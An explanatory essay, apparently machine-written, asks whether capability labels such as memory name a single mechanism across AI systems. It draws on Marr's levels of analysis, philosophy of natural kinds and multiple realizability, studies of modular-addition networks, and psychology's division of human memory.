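# Do capability labels such as memory, planning and tool use name one mechanism across AI systems?

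## The question, and one fact remembered in four ways

People apply capability labels such as *memory*, *planning* and *tool use* to an AI system based on what it can do. The same labels cover systems that differ greatly inside. It is an open question whether each label names one mechanism (one set of parts and one series of steps that together produce the behaviour) or only a result that many mechanisms can produce.

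The practice is older than today's language models. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) compared 84 cognitive architectures, which are blueprints for a general artificial mind. Memory was one of the features an architecture needed to be included. The label was loose enough to fit designs that apply if-then rules to symbols, biologically inspired networks, and the many designs that combine the two.

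Memory is a convenient starting case because its parts are easy to identify. Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Which nut am I allergic to?", and it correctly answers "almonds". The assistant could have remembered this in any of four ways, and nobody could tell which from this answer alone. Someone may have trained the fact into the network beforehand (the weights assistant). The user may have typed it earlier in the conversation, so it is still in the prompt (the context assistant). The model may be recurrent, meaning that it keeps only a running state of fixed size as it reads, and that state may still contain the fact (the running-state assistant). Or ordinary software may have saved the fact in a note, found the note when the user asked the question, and pasted it into the prompt (the file assistant).

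### Where the fact sits

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes which token is likely to come next. Its weights are numbers set by training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. All four assistants need weights to process the question, but only the weights assistant also stores the allergy in them. A developer has to put it there by training the model further on text that contains it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) did this with invented facts, such as that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions without giving the fact in the prompt, so any effect of the training had to come from the weights. Without the further training, the model got 4% of these questions right under lenient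 grading, compared with 91% when the fact was in its prompt.

The context is the text available to a model during one run and the internal values it computes from that text. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, those values include a cache with an entry for every token so far, and a process called attention uses the entries relevant to the next word. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, put the cache's growth at 56 kilobytes per token for one small model. After about a month of use, the cache would take up 5.7 gigabytes, more than the model's compressed weights.

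A recurrent model uses each token to update a fixed-size block of numbers. This running state is technically part of the context, since the model computes it from the text. It needs its own name because the sentence about almonds no longer has a separate entry, and only its effect on the block remains. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that the number of associations such models retrieve correctly grows roughly in proportion to the size of the block.

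Recent models often mix the two designs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H among those that combine recurrent layers with attention layers, and *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes how Qwen3.5 keeps both a growing cache and a fixed-size state. The running-state assistant is therefore a simplification. A hybrid model could recall the allergy from either the cache or the state, and a reader could not tell which from its answer.

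An external store is a file, database or note outside the model whose contents software fetches and places in the context. A record of the user's allergy can affect the assistant's answers only if the software loads it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examined agents built with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, and reported that memory files that exceeded their allotted space had no influence on the run in progress.

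The software that does the loading is part of the scaffold, the ordinary program that builds a model's prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its files. *SIA* (2026) similarly defines the scaffold as the "fixed, non-weight component of the agent", and includes the standing instructions that begin every prompt. The file assistant is therefore a model, a scaffold and a store, and the fact passes through all three before reaching the user.

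Surveys disagree about which of these arrangements to cover as memory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define memory as a persistent state, written during training or use, that the system can later address and that reliably influences the model's output. All four assistants meet this definition. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, complain that the word is "often used ambiguously" and limit their survey to mechanisms inside the model that change over time. This excludes two of the four assistants, because it leaves out fixed weights and scaffold-managed notes. *Learning to Remember* (2026) ties memory to a life cycle of storing, updating, resolving conflicts and deleting, and observes that a system with a long context or a search tool can still lack reliable long-term memory.

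Even the boundaries between the stores are disputed. Zhang and colleagues report that there is no consensus on whether a document that software has fetched into the prompt counts as external or contextual memory. In this report's terms, the almond note is in an external store until the scaffold fetches it, and then a copy is also in the context.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, offered a way to say exactly where such systems agree and where they differ. His working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four "nearly independent" levels at which one can describe the nervous system. By 1982 he had three, which cognitive scientists still use. The top level is the task a system performs and why that task is the right one. The middle level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents information.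 The bottom level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Its task is addition, because the total should be the same whatever order the items are entered in. One register may add decimal digits and carry, while another works in binary, and either procedure could run on gears or circuits. Two registers that always give the same total can therefore have little in common below the top level.

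For software it makes sense to let the bottom level include programs and files as well as hardware. The four assistants then look like this:

| | Task | Procedure | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights assistant | Name the nut | Compute the answer from the question alone | Trained weights that hold the fact |
| Context assistant | Name the nut | Pick out the user's earlier sentence and draw the answer from it | Attention layers and a growing cache |
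| Running-state assistant | Name the nut | Read the answer out of a compressed summary | Recurrent layers and a fixed-size block of numbers |
| File assistant | Name the nut | Search for a note, paste it into the prompt, then draw the answer from it | Scaffold, stored file, and a model that reads the prompt |

The differences are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The file assistant and the context assistant share their last step. Sorting by hardware would group the other three assistants together, because weights, cache and running state are all arrays of numbers that can be stored in the same chip's memory, and only the file assistant needs anything else. The entries in the "task" column also match only because the task is described broadly. If the task is to name the nut that the user *most recently* reported, the weights assistant cannot do it for anything the user said after training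 ended.

Errors sometimes reveal which procedure a system used, but a correct answer alone does not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which applies Marr's scheme to language models, cites an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. A program that counted the letters would do equally well on both. The paper's explanation is that 30 appears more often in ordinary text, and a model trained to predict text tends to favour common continuations. If tested only on lists of 30 letters, GPT-4 would have looked much like a counting program.

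### Three questions inside "is it the same ability?"

Someone who asks whether two systems have the same ability may be asking about outcomes: do they give the right answer to the same questions? They may be asking about procedure, which takes evidence about the steps in between. Or they may want to know about predictions, that is, whether findings about one system's failures, about how to update it, and about how well it transfers information to new tasks will hold for the other system as well. (Philosophers treat this last matter under the heading of natural kinds.)

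The almond example has one outcome and several procedures. Zhu and colleagues provide an opposite case, in which most of the procedure stays the same but the predictions change. They wrote 100 conversations of thirty rounds each, in which a user mentions facts such as a drug allergy in passing and the question comes only at the end. With its full cache, the model recalled the facts 97% of the time. The researchers then cut the cache to a fifth of its size before the question arrived, trying several standard rules for choosing which entries to keep, and recall fell to between 0 and 1%. The model's weights and attention layers were the same throughout. Both versions could be labelled "recall from context", but it would be badly wrong to expect similar reliability from them on that basis.

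How a system fails matters as well as how often. In 99% of the failures, the assistant asked the user to supply the fact again, and it never invented a different drug. The weights assistant may not fail the same way. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Meets Brain* that weights hold knowledge as probabilities rather than exact records, so a model is prone to state something false when it lacks firm evidence.

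The four assistants differ most visibly in how they are updated. Suppose new tests show that the user is allergic to hazelnuts and can eat almonds. In the file assistant, somebody edits a line. In the context assistant, the user types a correction, but the old sentence stays in the context, and *When Context Changes* (2026) treats the resulting errors as a competition between the earlier statement and the later one. The running-state assistant has no separate line to edit, so the correction must alter a block that also holds everything else.

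The assistant that stores the fact in its weights needs more training, which can damage other facts. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When each round of training repeated a single sentence in two formats, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per round, it answered 46% correctly. Both results involve facts stored in weights, so the gap is a reason to doubt that "recall from weights" is itself a uniform category.

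Transfer would be needed if the user asked whether marzipan is safe, because the assistant would have to combine the allergy with the fact that marzipan contains almonds. O'Neill and colleagues measured something close to this by grading answers both leniently, giving credit for stating the relevant fact, and strictly, requiring the conclusion that the question called for. After training on repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, so the model could often recite a fact that it failed to apply. A test limited to the question "which nut?" would not detect this failure. Training on varied examples cut the difference to 3 or 4 points.

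### What depends on the answer

A result, a safety test or a repair carries over from one system to another only if the label tracks something the two systems share, and a shared label is weak evidence of that. Engineers who want an assistant to "remember" have to decide where to store the information, and that choice can greatly affect performance. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared ways of giving a robot-like agent the benefit of past experience. Fetching past experience into the context nearly tripled a model's success rate without changing its weights, though this comparison was exploratory, not one of the study's pre-registered main tests. Fetching also did far better than distilling experience into the weights. In a more direct test on single facts, *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports recall of 0.80 for a set of 100 facts in the prompt and 0.30 for the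 same facts written into the weights.

Benchmark results can mislead in the same way. The usual tests of cache compression shrink a prompt that already contains the final question, so the compression rule can keep whatever that question needs. A deployed assistant has to discard cache entries before the user asks the question. Zhu and colleagues found that recall with one popular rule, SnapKV, fell from 83% to 1% when they hid the question. Both are "memory" scores on the same conversations, but only the lower one applies to an assistant that compresses its cache during the conversation.

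The worry with safety tests is that people test a bare model and then deploy a model inside a scaffold. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) use the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a model's answers about described situations predict what an agent built on it will do. They consider this assumption strong and unsupported, though they concede that the evidence against it is preliminary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites some evidence of this kind, a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that coding agents offer their models between 0 and 35 tools, and it argues that comparisons between agents running different models cannot show whether the scaffold or the model caused a difference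 in behaviour. In the allergy example, a test with "I am allergic to almonds" in the prompt can show that the model handles the warning sensibly, but not that the file assistant will fetch it.

Repairs are the clearest case. If the user asks for the allergy record to be deleted, the file assistant's operator can remove the note and check that it is gone. The operator of the weights assistant might train the model until it no longer answers the question, but that would be much weaker evidence that the fact is gone. For facts on which a model failed every question after later training, O'Neill and colleagues found that a median of 69% of the original boost to the fact's probability remained. Zhu and colleagues point out that a cache that has probably dropped the fact doesn't guarantee deletion either.

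Some fixes should still carry over between assistants that share a step. When Zhu and colleagues had a model extract lasting facts into a separate store, it recalled the allergy in 51% of cases, limited by how often it had recorded the fact. Of the four assistants, only the file assistant would benefit from better note-taking. A method that made models prefer a correction to the statement it replaces would help the context assistant, and it should also help the file assistant when an old note and a new one appear in the same prompt.

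## Criteria for calling different things one kind

A fix carries over from one assistant to another when the two share whatever made the fix work. Philosophers apply a similar test to categories in general. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised, and the usual sign of one is that it supports induction, meaning that what people learn about some members reliably holds for the rest. The entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts dogs and hurricanes with "round and green things". Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are all round and green, but knowing this about an object helps predict almost nothing else about it. Studying some systems that "remember" might likewise reveal almost nothing about the others, or it might reveal a great deal, as studying some dogs does about other dogs.

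Natural kinds can include things that people have made. In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) mentions synthetic chemicals, genetically engineered organisms and AI systems as artificial things that seem no less real than natural ones. Natural kinds can also depend on human convention. Marriage is a convention, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment.

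### Essences, clusters and causal networks

The strictest test for a kind requires an essence, a property that every member has and nothing else does. Water is the standard example. Every sample consists of H2O molecules, and this structure causes water to boil and freeze as it does. A chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample can therefore expect the same result from the next.

Few categories pass this test, and many philosophers of science think few natural kinds do. The test would also rule out most capability labels before anyone looked at the evidence. The weights assistant and the file assistant from the almond example share many features, but only ones that every language model has, including models that were never given information about the allergy.

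Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, proposed a looser test. He defined a kind as a property cluster, a set of features that regularly occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No member needs to have every feature. For example, de Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that the bodily process behind a disease explains why its symptoms, response to treatment and prognosis tend to go together. A doctor who recognises some of the symptoms can predict the likely course of the illness, even in a patient who lacks one of them. The mechanism justifies this prediction, because without it the features might have occurred together by chance.

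Khalidi objects to the strict version of Boyd's test because often nothing that could properly be called a mechanism holds the features together, and sometimes independent causes repeatedly produce the same combination without anything keeping it in balance. He prefers to think of kinds as "nodes in causal networks", where a property or combination of properties counts as a kind if it has systematic causal links to other properties. Those links may depend on a thing's surroundings or role as well as on what is inside it. Keeping facts in a file that people can edit might qualify, since it makes records easy to correct and delete, and also lets an intruder tamper with them.

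This test's weakness is that it is easier to pass, since almost everything has causal links to something. Khalidi allows that researchers sometimes identify a kind with a single property in a causal network and sometimes with several, and the network alone doesn't settle how many to include.

### Kinds defined by what they do

One criterion is function. A mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whether it is a spring and a bar, a box with a door or a tray of glue, so you can't tell from a new device's materials whether it is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor in 1972 gave mousetraps and engine valve lifters as everyday examples of kinds defined by function. By this criterion, states belong together if they have the same typical causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is whatever state results from injury and leads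 to distress, crying out and a search for relief.

Most capability labels look like functional categories. People say that a system recalls a fact if it is given the fact and later answers a question about it correctly, and they don't usually check how it did so.

Functional kinds allow for multiple realization, which means that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. *Multiple Realizability* (Endicott, 2005) describes this as variability in both "the mechanism and materials" from which one type of thing can be made. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against the theory that each type of mental state is identical to one type of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were identical to a single physical kind, all these animals would need to have that kind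 of state, as would any android or Martian that could be in pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false, and concluded that pain is not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. Whether a given category has several realizers is an empirical question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* explains that scientists might have found the same neural process behind all memory, just as they found H2O in all water. It concludes that memory is probably multiply realizable and water is not.

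In 1974 Fodor extended Putnam's argument from mental states to whole sciences. Economists generalise about payments, but people pay with coins, notes and cheques. To restate an economic law in physical terms, a physicist would need a long list of unrelated physical events joined by "or", and no physical law is about a list like that. Fodor concluded that sciences such as economics and psychology can have kinds that don't correspond to any kind in physics.

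Putnam later used multiple realization against functionalism, the view that mental states are functional states. By 1988 he was arguing that two systems can share a mental state even when their computational states differ. In Marr's terms, the systems can differ in their procedures as well as their parts, as the four almond assistants do.

### Jade, and whether different realizers support predictions

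Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that a category is a poor basis for prediction if its members differ greatly in their underlying makeup. His example was jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but have different chemical compositions. Suppose a geologist examines thousands of pieces of jade, finds that they are all green, and concludes that jade is green. If every piece was jadeite, the sample is good evidence about jadeite but doesn't support a conclusion about jade as a whole, because it included no nephrite.

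Kim thought that a particular pain has only the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If those states differed as much as Putnam and Fodor claimed, he thought, there would be no reason to expect a finding about one to hold for another.

Researchers can easily make this mistake with AI systems. In the allergy tests described earlier, an assistant whose compressed cache had lost the fact nearly always asked the user to repeat it. A researcher who tested many assistants of this design might conclude that assistants in general ask again when they forget. But an assistant that relies on its weights could invent an answer instead, and the researcher could not have predicted this from the sample.

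Kim still thought psychology was possible, but only through separate "local reductions", each of which explains a mental state physically for one type of structure, probably one narrower than a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these with physical explanations of temperature. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but a different average in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place. Even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature.

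But the comparison also counts against Kim. Heat flows from a hotter body to a cooler one whether they are gases or solids, so physicists can generalise across the realizers of temperature as well as within each one. Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist, gave a human example in 1984. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit, even though people may have learned the number in many ways, with different neural events each time.

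Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that jade and pain are different sorts of category. Jade is just jadeite or nephrite, while pain has its own role in psychology, and researchers have to find out whether reliable generalisations hold for everything that fills that role. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why such generalisations would hold if the things that fill the role are so different.

Block offered an explanation the same year. The laws of nature limit how something that performs a demanding function can be built, and evolution or a designer then favours the versions that work. Different realizers may end up alike because they had to meet the same constraints. For example, bats, birds and aeroplanes all have to generate enough lift to support their weight, so a heavier flyer needs larger wings or a higher speed, whatever its wings are made of.

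The explanation supports only predictions that follow from the constraint. It gives no reason to think that an aeroplane's wing heals like a bird's. Similarly, any fixed-size memory store in an AI system will lose detail if facts keep arriving, whether the store is a recurrent model's running state or a cache with a size limit. But the constraint doesn't determine which facts are lost first, or whether the system will detect the loss. Because a label can support some inductions and not others, asking only whether it names a kind is often too blunt.

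### Lumping and splitting

Researchers lump when they put things into one category and split when they divide them among several. If a mechanism defines each kind, as in Boyd's account, the rule for choosing seems simple. Researchers should split a category if they find two mechanisms behind it, and lump two categories if one mechanism explains both.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, argued in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that this rule cannot work without some convention, because people have to decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. A blog post on the dispute, *In Response to Craver* (2016), quotes his conclusion that researchers can lump or split the same kind differently depending on which mechanism they consider.

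Each of these decisions could go either way for the almond assistants. A researcher studying how a fact enters memory would separate the file assistant, whose software writes a note, from the context assistant, which keeps the user's own words. A researcher studying how the model uses the fact would see that both assistants read it from the prompt. Researchers might still disagree about whether reading a tidy note and reading a passing remark are the same type of process. They might also disagree about whether the file assistant's recall mechanism includes the search for the note or begins only once the note has reached the model.

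Defenders of Boyd point out that his account never required one mechanism per kind, and that several may work together to keep a cluster of features stable. De Canson argues that the standard objections to the account shouldn't stop philosophers from applying it to diseases. Philosophers could also drop the mechanism and require only that the features reliably stay together, but researchers would then have less basis for saying when a pattern will break down.

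Craver claims that convention plays some part in classification and that nobody can remove it entirely. This doesn't make classification arbitrary. The investigator's purposes help determine the question, but once someone asks whether two assistants read the fact from the prompt, the answer depends on the assistants.

### One sum, two algorithms or one

Small networks that do arithmetic illustrate this choice well because researchers can examine them in full. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do modular addition, which wraps around as hours do on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. They used 59 numbers instead of 12. In the networks they examined most closely, training had arranged the numbers around a circle and given each a pair of coordinates. The paper describes two ways of computing the answer from these coordinates.

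The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two input numbers, *a* and *b*. The network has their coordinates rather than their angles, so it must multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle, and the correct sum gets the highest score.

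The pizza algorithm adds two numbers by taking the midpoint between them on a circle, and needs no multiplication. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards the 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5, while the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards the 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, so a midpoint anywhere on the line between 3 and 9, except the exact centre, stands for 6. Every other sum has its own line, and the network finds the nearest one, much like finding which slice of a pizza the midpoint falls in. An absolute value, which ordinary network layers compute easily, lets the network treat opposite slices as the same.

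The pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. This factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle and reaches zero when they are opposite. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult, so the network uses several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got them all right.

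Two measurements supported the split. In the pizza network, a small change to the first number's coordinates affected the scores in almost the same way as a change to the second number's, with a similarity of 99%, compared with 33% in the clock network. The pizza network's score for the correct answer also depended heavily on the gap between the two numbers, while the clock network's did not. The researchers could move networks from one group to the other by adjusting how much the networks used attention, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The division still left out most of the single-layer networks that learned the task, because only 34% of them had the circular arrangement that both algorithms need.

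McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, grouped clock and pizza together again. They compare the two to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. They argue that the common algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 or any of several others. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons responds in a wave that repeats at a particular frequency, so it responds to some wrong answers as well as the correct one. Groups with different frequencies respond to different wrong answers, so together they single out the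 correct one.

This description is so broad that, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies its central definition, so it is unsurprising that both kinds of network fit it. Better support comes from their theory's prediction that a network needs only a few frequencies, with the number growing roughly as the logarithm of the modulus (the number at which addition wraps around). They found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. Single-layer networks that don't learn their own coordinates for the numbers fall outside the category, because they use far more frequencies, about half as many as there are numbers.

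It is unclear which of Marr's levels the common algorithm belongs to. McCracken and colleagues place it at the top level, which describes the task. But the algorithm is a way of finding the answer, so it seems more like a procedure, described in less detail than "clock" or "pizza".

Later that year, several of the same researchers challenged the split in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the internal values in the first layer formed a flat disc in both, which is what adding the two positions produces. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They also found that neither of the 2023 measurements always separates the two groups.

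Some differences remain. A few neurons in the clock networks computed a term of the kind multiplication would give, and the two groups' symmetry measurements overlapped but still differed clearly overall. A third design, which keeps the two numbers side by side instead of adding their positions, formed a doughnut shape instead of the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still group this design with the others, arguing that the disc is a flattened doughnut.

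This disagreement is partly about a fact, whether the trained networks rely on multiplication, and the later evidence suggests that they mostly don't. It is also about whether a disc and a flattened doughnut are one kind or two, which depends on what someone wants to predict.

| What the researcher compares | Resulting groups | What the grouping helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the gap between the numbers | Clock apart from pizza | Which sums a network gets wrong when only one circle is left |
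| Shape of the first layer's values | Clock with pizza, side-by-side design apart | How soon the values form a circle in a deeper network |
| Combination of several frequencies | All three together | How many frequencies a network needs for a larger modulus |

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows why comparing networks requires choosing a level of detail. It treats two descriptions of a procedure as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. If a description specifies every internal value, only one network can fit it, so no two different networks count as the same. If it specifies only inputs and outputs, every network that gives the right answers fits it. A useful comparison needs a level of detail between these two.

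Sun and Toneva tested this with networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. They then scored how hard it was to distinguish the procedures using the networks' internal values, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting scored 0.01 against counting, so a reader could reasonably count six procedures or just two, sorting and counting.

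Choosing a level doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different algorithms can match the internal workings of one network, even when researchers intervene on the network to check the match. Finding that two networks both fit "sorting" therefore doesn't rule out that they also fit other procedures.

### Questions to ask about a capability label

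The following questions apply to any claim that two systems share an ability. Marr's levels are a convenient way to specify whether the claim is about the systems' task, procedure or parts.

1. At which level do the systems match, and in how much detail? A match at the level of the task, like that between the four almond assistants, leaves the procedure open.
2. At that level, what do the systems share apart from the success that earned them the label? If there is nothing else, the label is like "round and green".
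3. What keeps the shared features together? It could be a common mechanism or a constraint that any solution has to meet. It could also be a habit among developers, which might change with the next product.
4. Have findings about some of the systems held for others that work differently? Fifty tests of assistants that all keep facts in the context are fifty pieces of jadeite.
5. Would a little more or less detail change the grouping, and what is the grouping for? Someone who has to delete the allergy record should split the assistants by where they keep it, but someone who is improving how models read their prompts can lump the context and file assistants together.

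## The dispute over memory in brains, notebooks and computers

Psychologists faced the question of whether human memory is one thing or several long before anyone asked it about language models. Pöyhönen (2015) recounts in *Memory as a cognitive kind* that they treated long-term memory as a single thing until about the middle of the twentieth century. They have since divided it several times and still disagree about where the divisions fall. Philosophers dispute whether the parts form one kind, and whether memory in notebooks and computers belongs to it too.

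### How psychologists split human memory

In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing parts of his brain's medial temporal lobes. Afterwards H.M. could follow a conversation but soon forgot it, and he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. But he could still learn skills. When he practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved from day to day without remembering that he had done it before.

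The case suggested that skills and recollections depend on different parts of the brain. But on its own, it could also mean that skills are just easier to retain, so a damaged memory can cope with them but not with facts. That explanation is less plausible when there is evidence that each kind of memory can occur without the other. Michaelian, in *Is memory a natural kind?* (2011), mentions that fear conditioning can occur without any memory of the events that caused it, and memory of the events without the fear.

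The neuroscientist Larry Squire divides memory into declarative memory, which people can consciously recall, and a mixed group of nondeclarative memories, which show up as changes in behaviour. Declarative memory includes semantic memory, for general knowledge, and episodic memory, for personal experiences.

| Type of memory | Example | Main brain structures |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative (semantic and episodic) | Knowing the capital of France; recalling last year's birthday | Medial temporal lobe and diencephalon |
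| Skills and habits | Riding a bicycle | Striatum |
| Priming | Recognising a word faster after seeing it recently | Neocortex |
| Conditioned emotion | Fearing a tone that used to come before a shock | Amygdala |
| Conditioned movement | Blinking at a tone that used to come before a puff of air | Cerebellum |
| Nonassociative learning | No longer flinching at a repeated noise | Reflex pathways |

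Most memory researchers accept that the brain has several memory systems. Memory could still be one kind, because a kind can have subkinds. Dingoes and pet dogs, for example, differ but have many features in common because of shared genetic and environmental causes, so biologists have good reason to group them together.

### Michaelian's three questions

Michaelian wanted a comparable procedure for memory. He assumes that each kind of memory corresponds to a kind of memory system, and that a full description of a system covers all three of Marr's levels. To decide whether two systems belong to one kind, he asks:

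1. Do they perform a common information-processing task?
2. Do they use a common procedure for it?
3. Do they share an implementation of that procedure, meaning the physical parts and processes that carry it out?

One "no" answer is enough to separate them. He gives the procedure and the implementation so much weight because he thinks they explain why a system's features occur together, as mechanisms do in Boyd's property clusters.

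Episodic and semantic memory can be grouped together. Both make information from the past available again, in a manageable amount and in time to be useful. Michaelian considers their procedures and brain mechanisms very similar, though he doesn't describe them in detail. The grouping also supports predictions, since amnesia affects both types of memory in similar ways.

Michaelian argues that human memory and the memory of a digital computer are not the same kind of thing. He doubts that they even share a task, because human memory has to select what to forget and computer memory does not. Even if they did share one, he sees no significant similarity in how they perform it or in what they are made of. He thinks that predictions of human memory's distortions based on a computer's errors would usually be wrong. He limits this conclusion to current digital computers and allows that a machine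 could have a memory.

His main conclusion is that human memory as a whole also fails, at the first question. He argues that most nondeclarative memory involves no information-processing task. When conditioning alters a reflex pathway, the change in the neurons is enough to explain the new response. Saying that the pathway now stores a rule explains nothing further. Similarly, one can describe a thermometer as processing information about heat, but physics explains everything it does.

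Declarative memory is different because it acts through reasoning. Michaelian gives the example of someone who remembers that every day this week has been warm, infers that today is warm too, and leaves home without a sweater. Explaining why this person left without a sweater requires mentioning what the memory was about. Michaelian makes an exception for priming and working memory (which holds a few items for some seconds while a person uses them). He counts both as cognitive but leaves open whether they form a kind with declarative memory.

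Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards, is a candidate for a general theory of learning that would unite the different kinds of memory. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues applied it in 2005 to both habits and deliberate choices, but they needed a different method for each. Their habit system stores a value for each action, while their deliberative system works out an action's likely consequences step by step. If the reward suddenly becomes worthless, the deliberative system adjusts quickly and the habit persists. Michaelian replies that "reinforcement learning" names a type of problem, which very different systems can solve in different ways.

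If Michaelian is right, psychologists should stop looking for a general theory of memory and be more careful about what their existing theories cover. His example is the psychologist John Anderson, who described memory as the management of a huge database of facts and experiences. Michaelian thinks this theory covers declarative memory, and perhaps priming, but Anderson sometimes presented it as a theory of memory in general.

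### Does a shared implementation ask too much?

Fodor and Kim disagreed about whether kinds defined by function can be natural kinds. Requiring a shared implementation would exclude many of these kinds, including mousetraps, since some use a spring and others use glue. The requirement therefore seems to assume Kim's position without arguing for it.

Michaelian replies that he asks only for "significant similarity", which allows some multiple realization. But he offers no measure of significance, and his own examples depend heavily on what counts as significant. He treats the differences between two people's episodic memory systems as minor. When critics point out that all the brain's memory systems rely on changes in the connections between neurons, he answers that this is "not particularly telling", because neurons can change in only so many ways. Both judgements are reasonable, but neither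 follows from the three questions.

His main conclusion depends less on this requirement than it seems to. If nondeclarative memory really has no information-processing task, it differs from declarative memory even when we compare only their tasks. His verdict on computers is easier to challenge because, without the demands for a common procedure and a common implementation, it depends on the claim that computers don't have to solve the problem of what to forget. Yet operating systems have for decades used rules for discarding data that no program has needed recently, and the cache-compression rules described earlier determine which parts of a conversation a language model loses.

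Michaelian also worries that a strict reader could describe the tasks of episodic and semantic memory so narrowly that even these two would count as different kinds. In that case, he says, one can appeal directly to the fact that declarative memory supports predictions and memory as a whole does not. Successful prediction then becomes the criterion, and the three questions become a guide to where predictions are likely to succeed. A shared implementation is a good reason to expect that a drug or an injury will affect two systems alike, but it isn't needed for predictions that depend only on the task.

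### Najenson's case for a general kind

In *Memory Systems and the Mnemic Character of Procedural Memory* (2022), the philosopher of memory Jonathan Najenson disputes the claim that nondeclarative memory is non-cognitive. According to Najenson, Michaelian separates cognitive from non-cognitive memory by whether a system stores content and whether a person can flexibly use what it retains. Najenson argues from several empirical cases that procedural memory, the nondeclarative memory for skills, meets both criteria.

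Handwriting makes the idea plausible. People usually sign their names with small finger movements, but they can also sign in large letters on a blackboard by moving the whole arm, and the two signatures look alike. This would be hard to explain if learning to sign had only strengthened a fixed set of commands to the finger muscles. People seem to retain something about the shape of the signature that can guide different muscles.

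The flexibility criterion is important because Michaelian's argument from simplicity could otherwise apply to declarative memory too. In principle, someone could describe the neurons behind a declarative memory and leave out what the memory is about. He answers this by pointing to the varied ways a remembered fact can affect behaviour through reasoning. If skills are also flexible, even to a lesser degree, he has less reason to treat them as mere changes in neurons.

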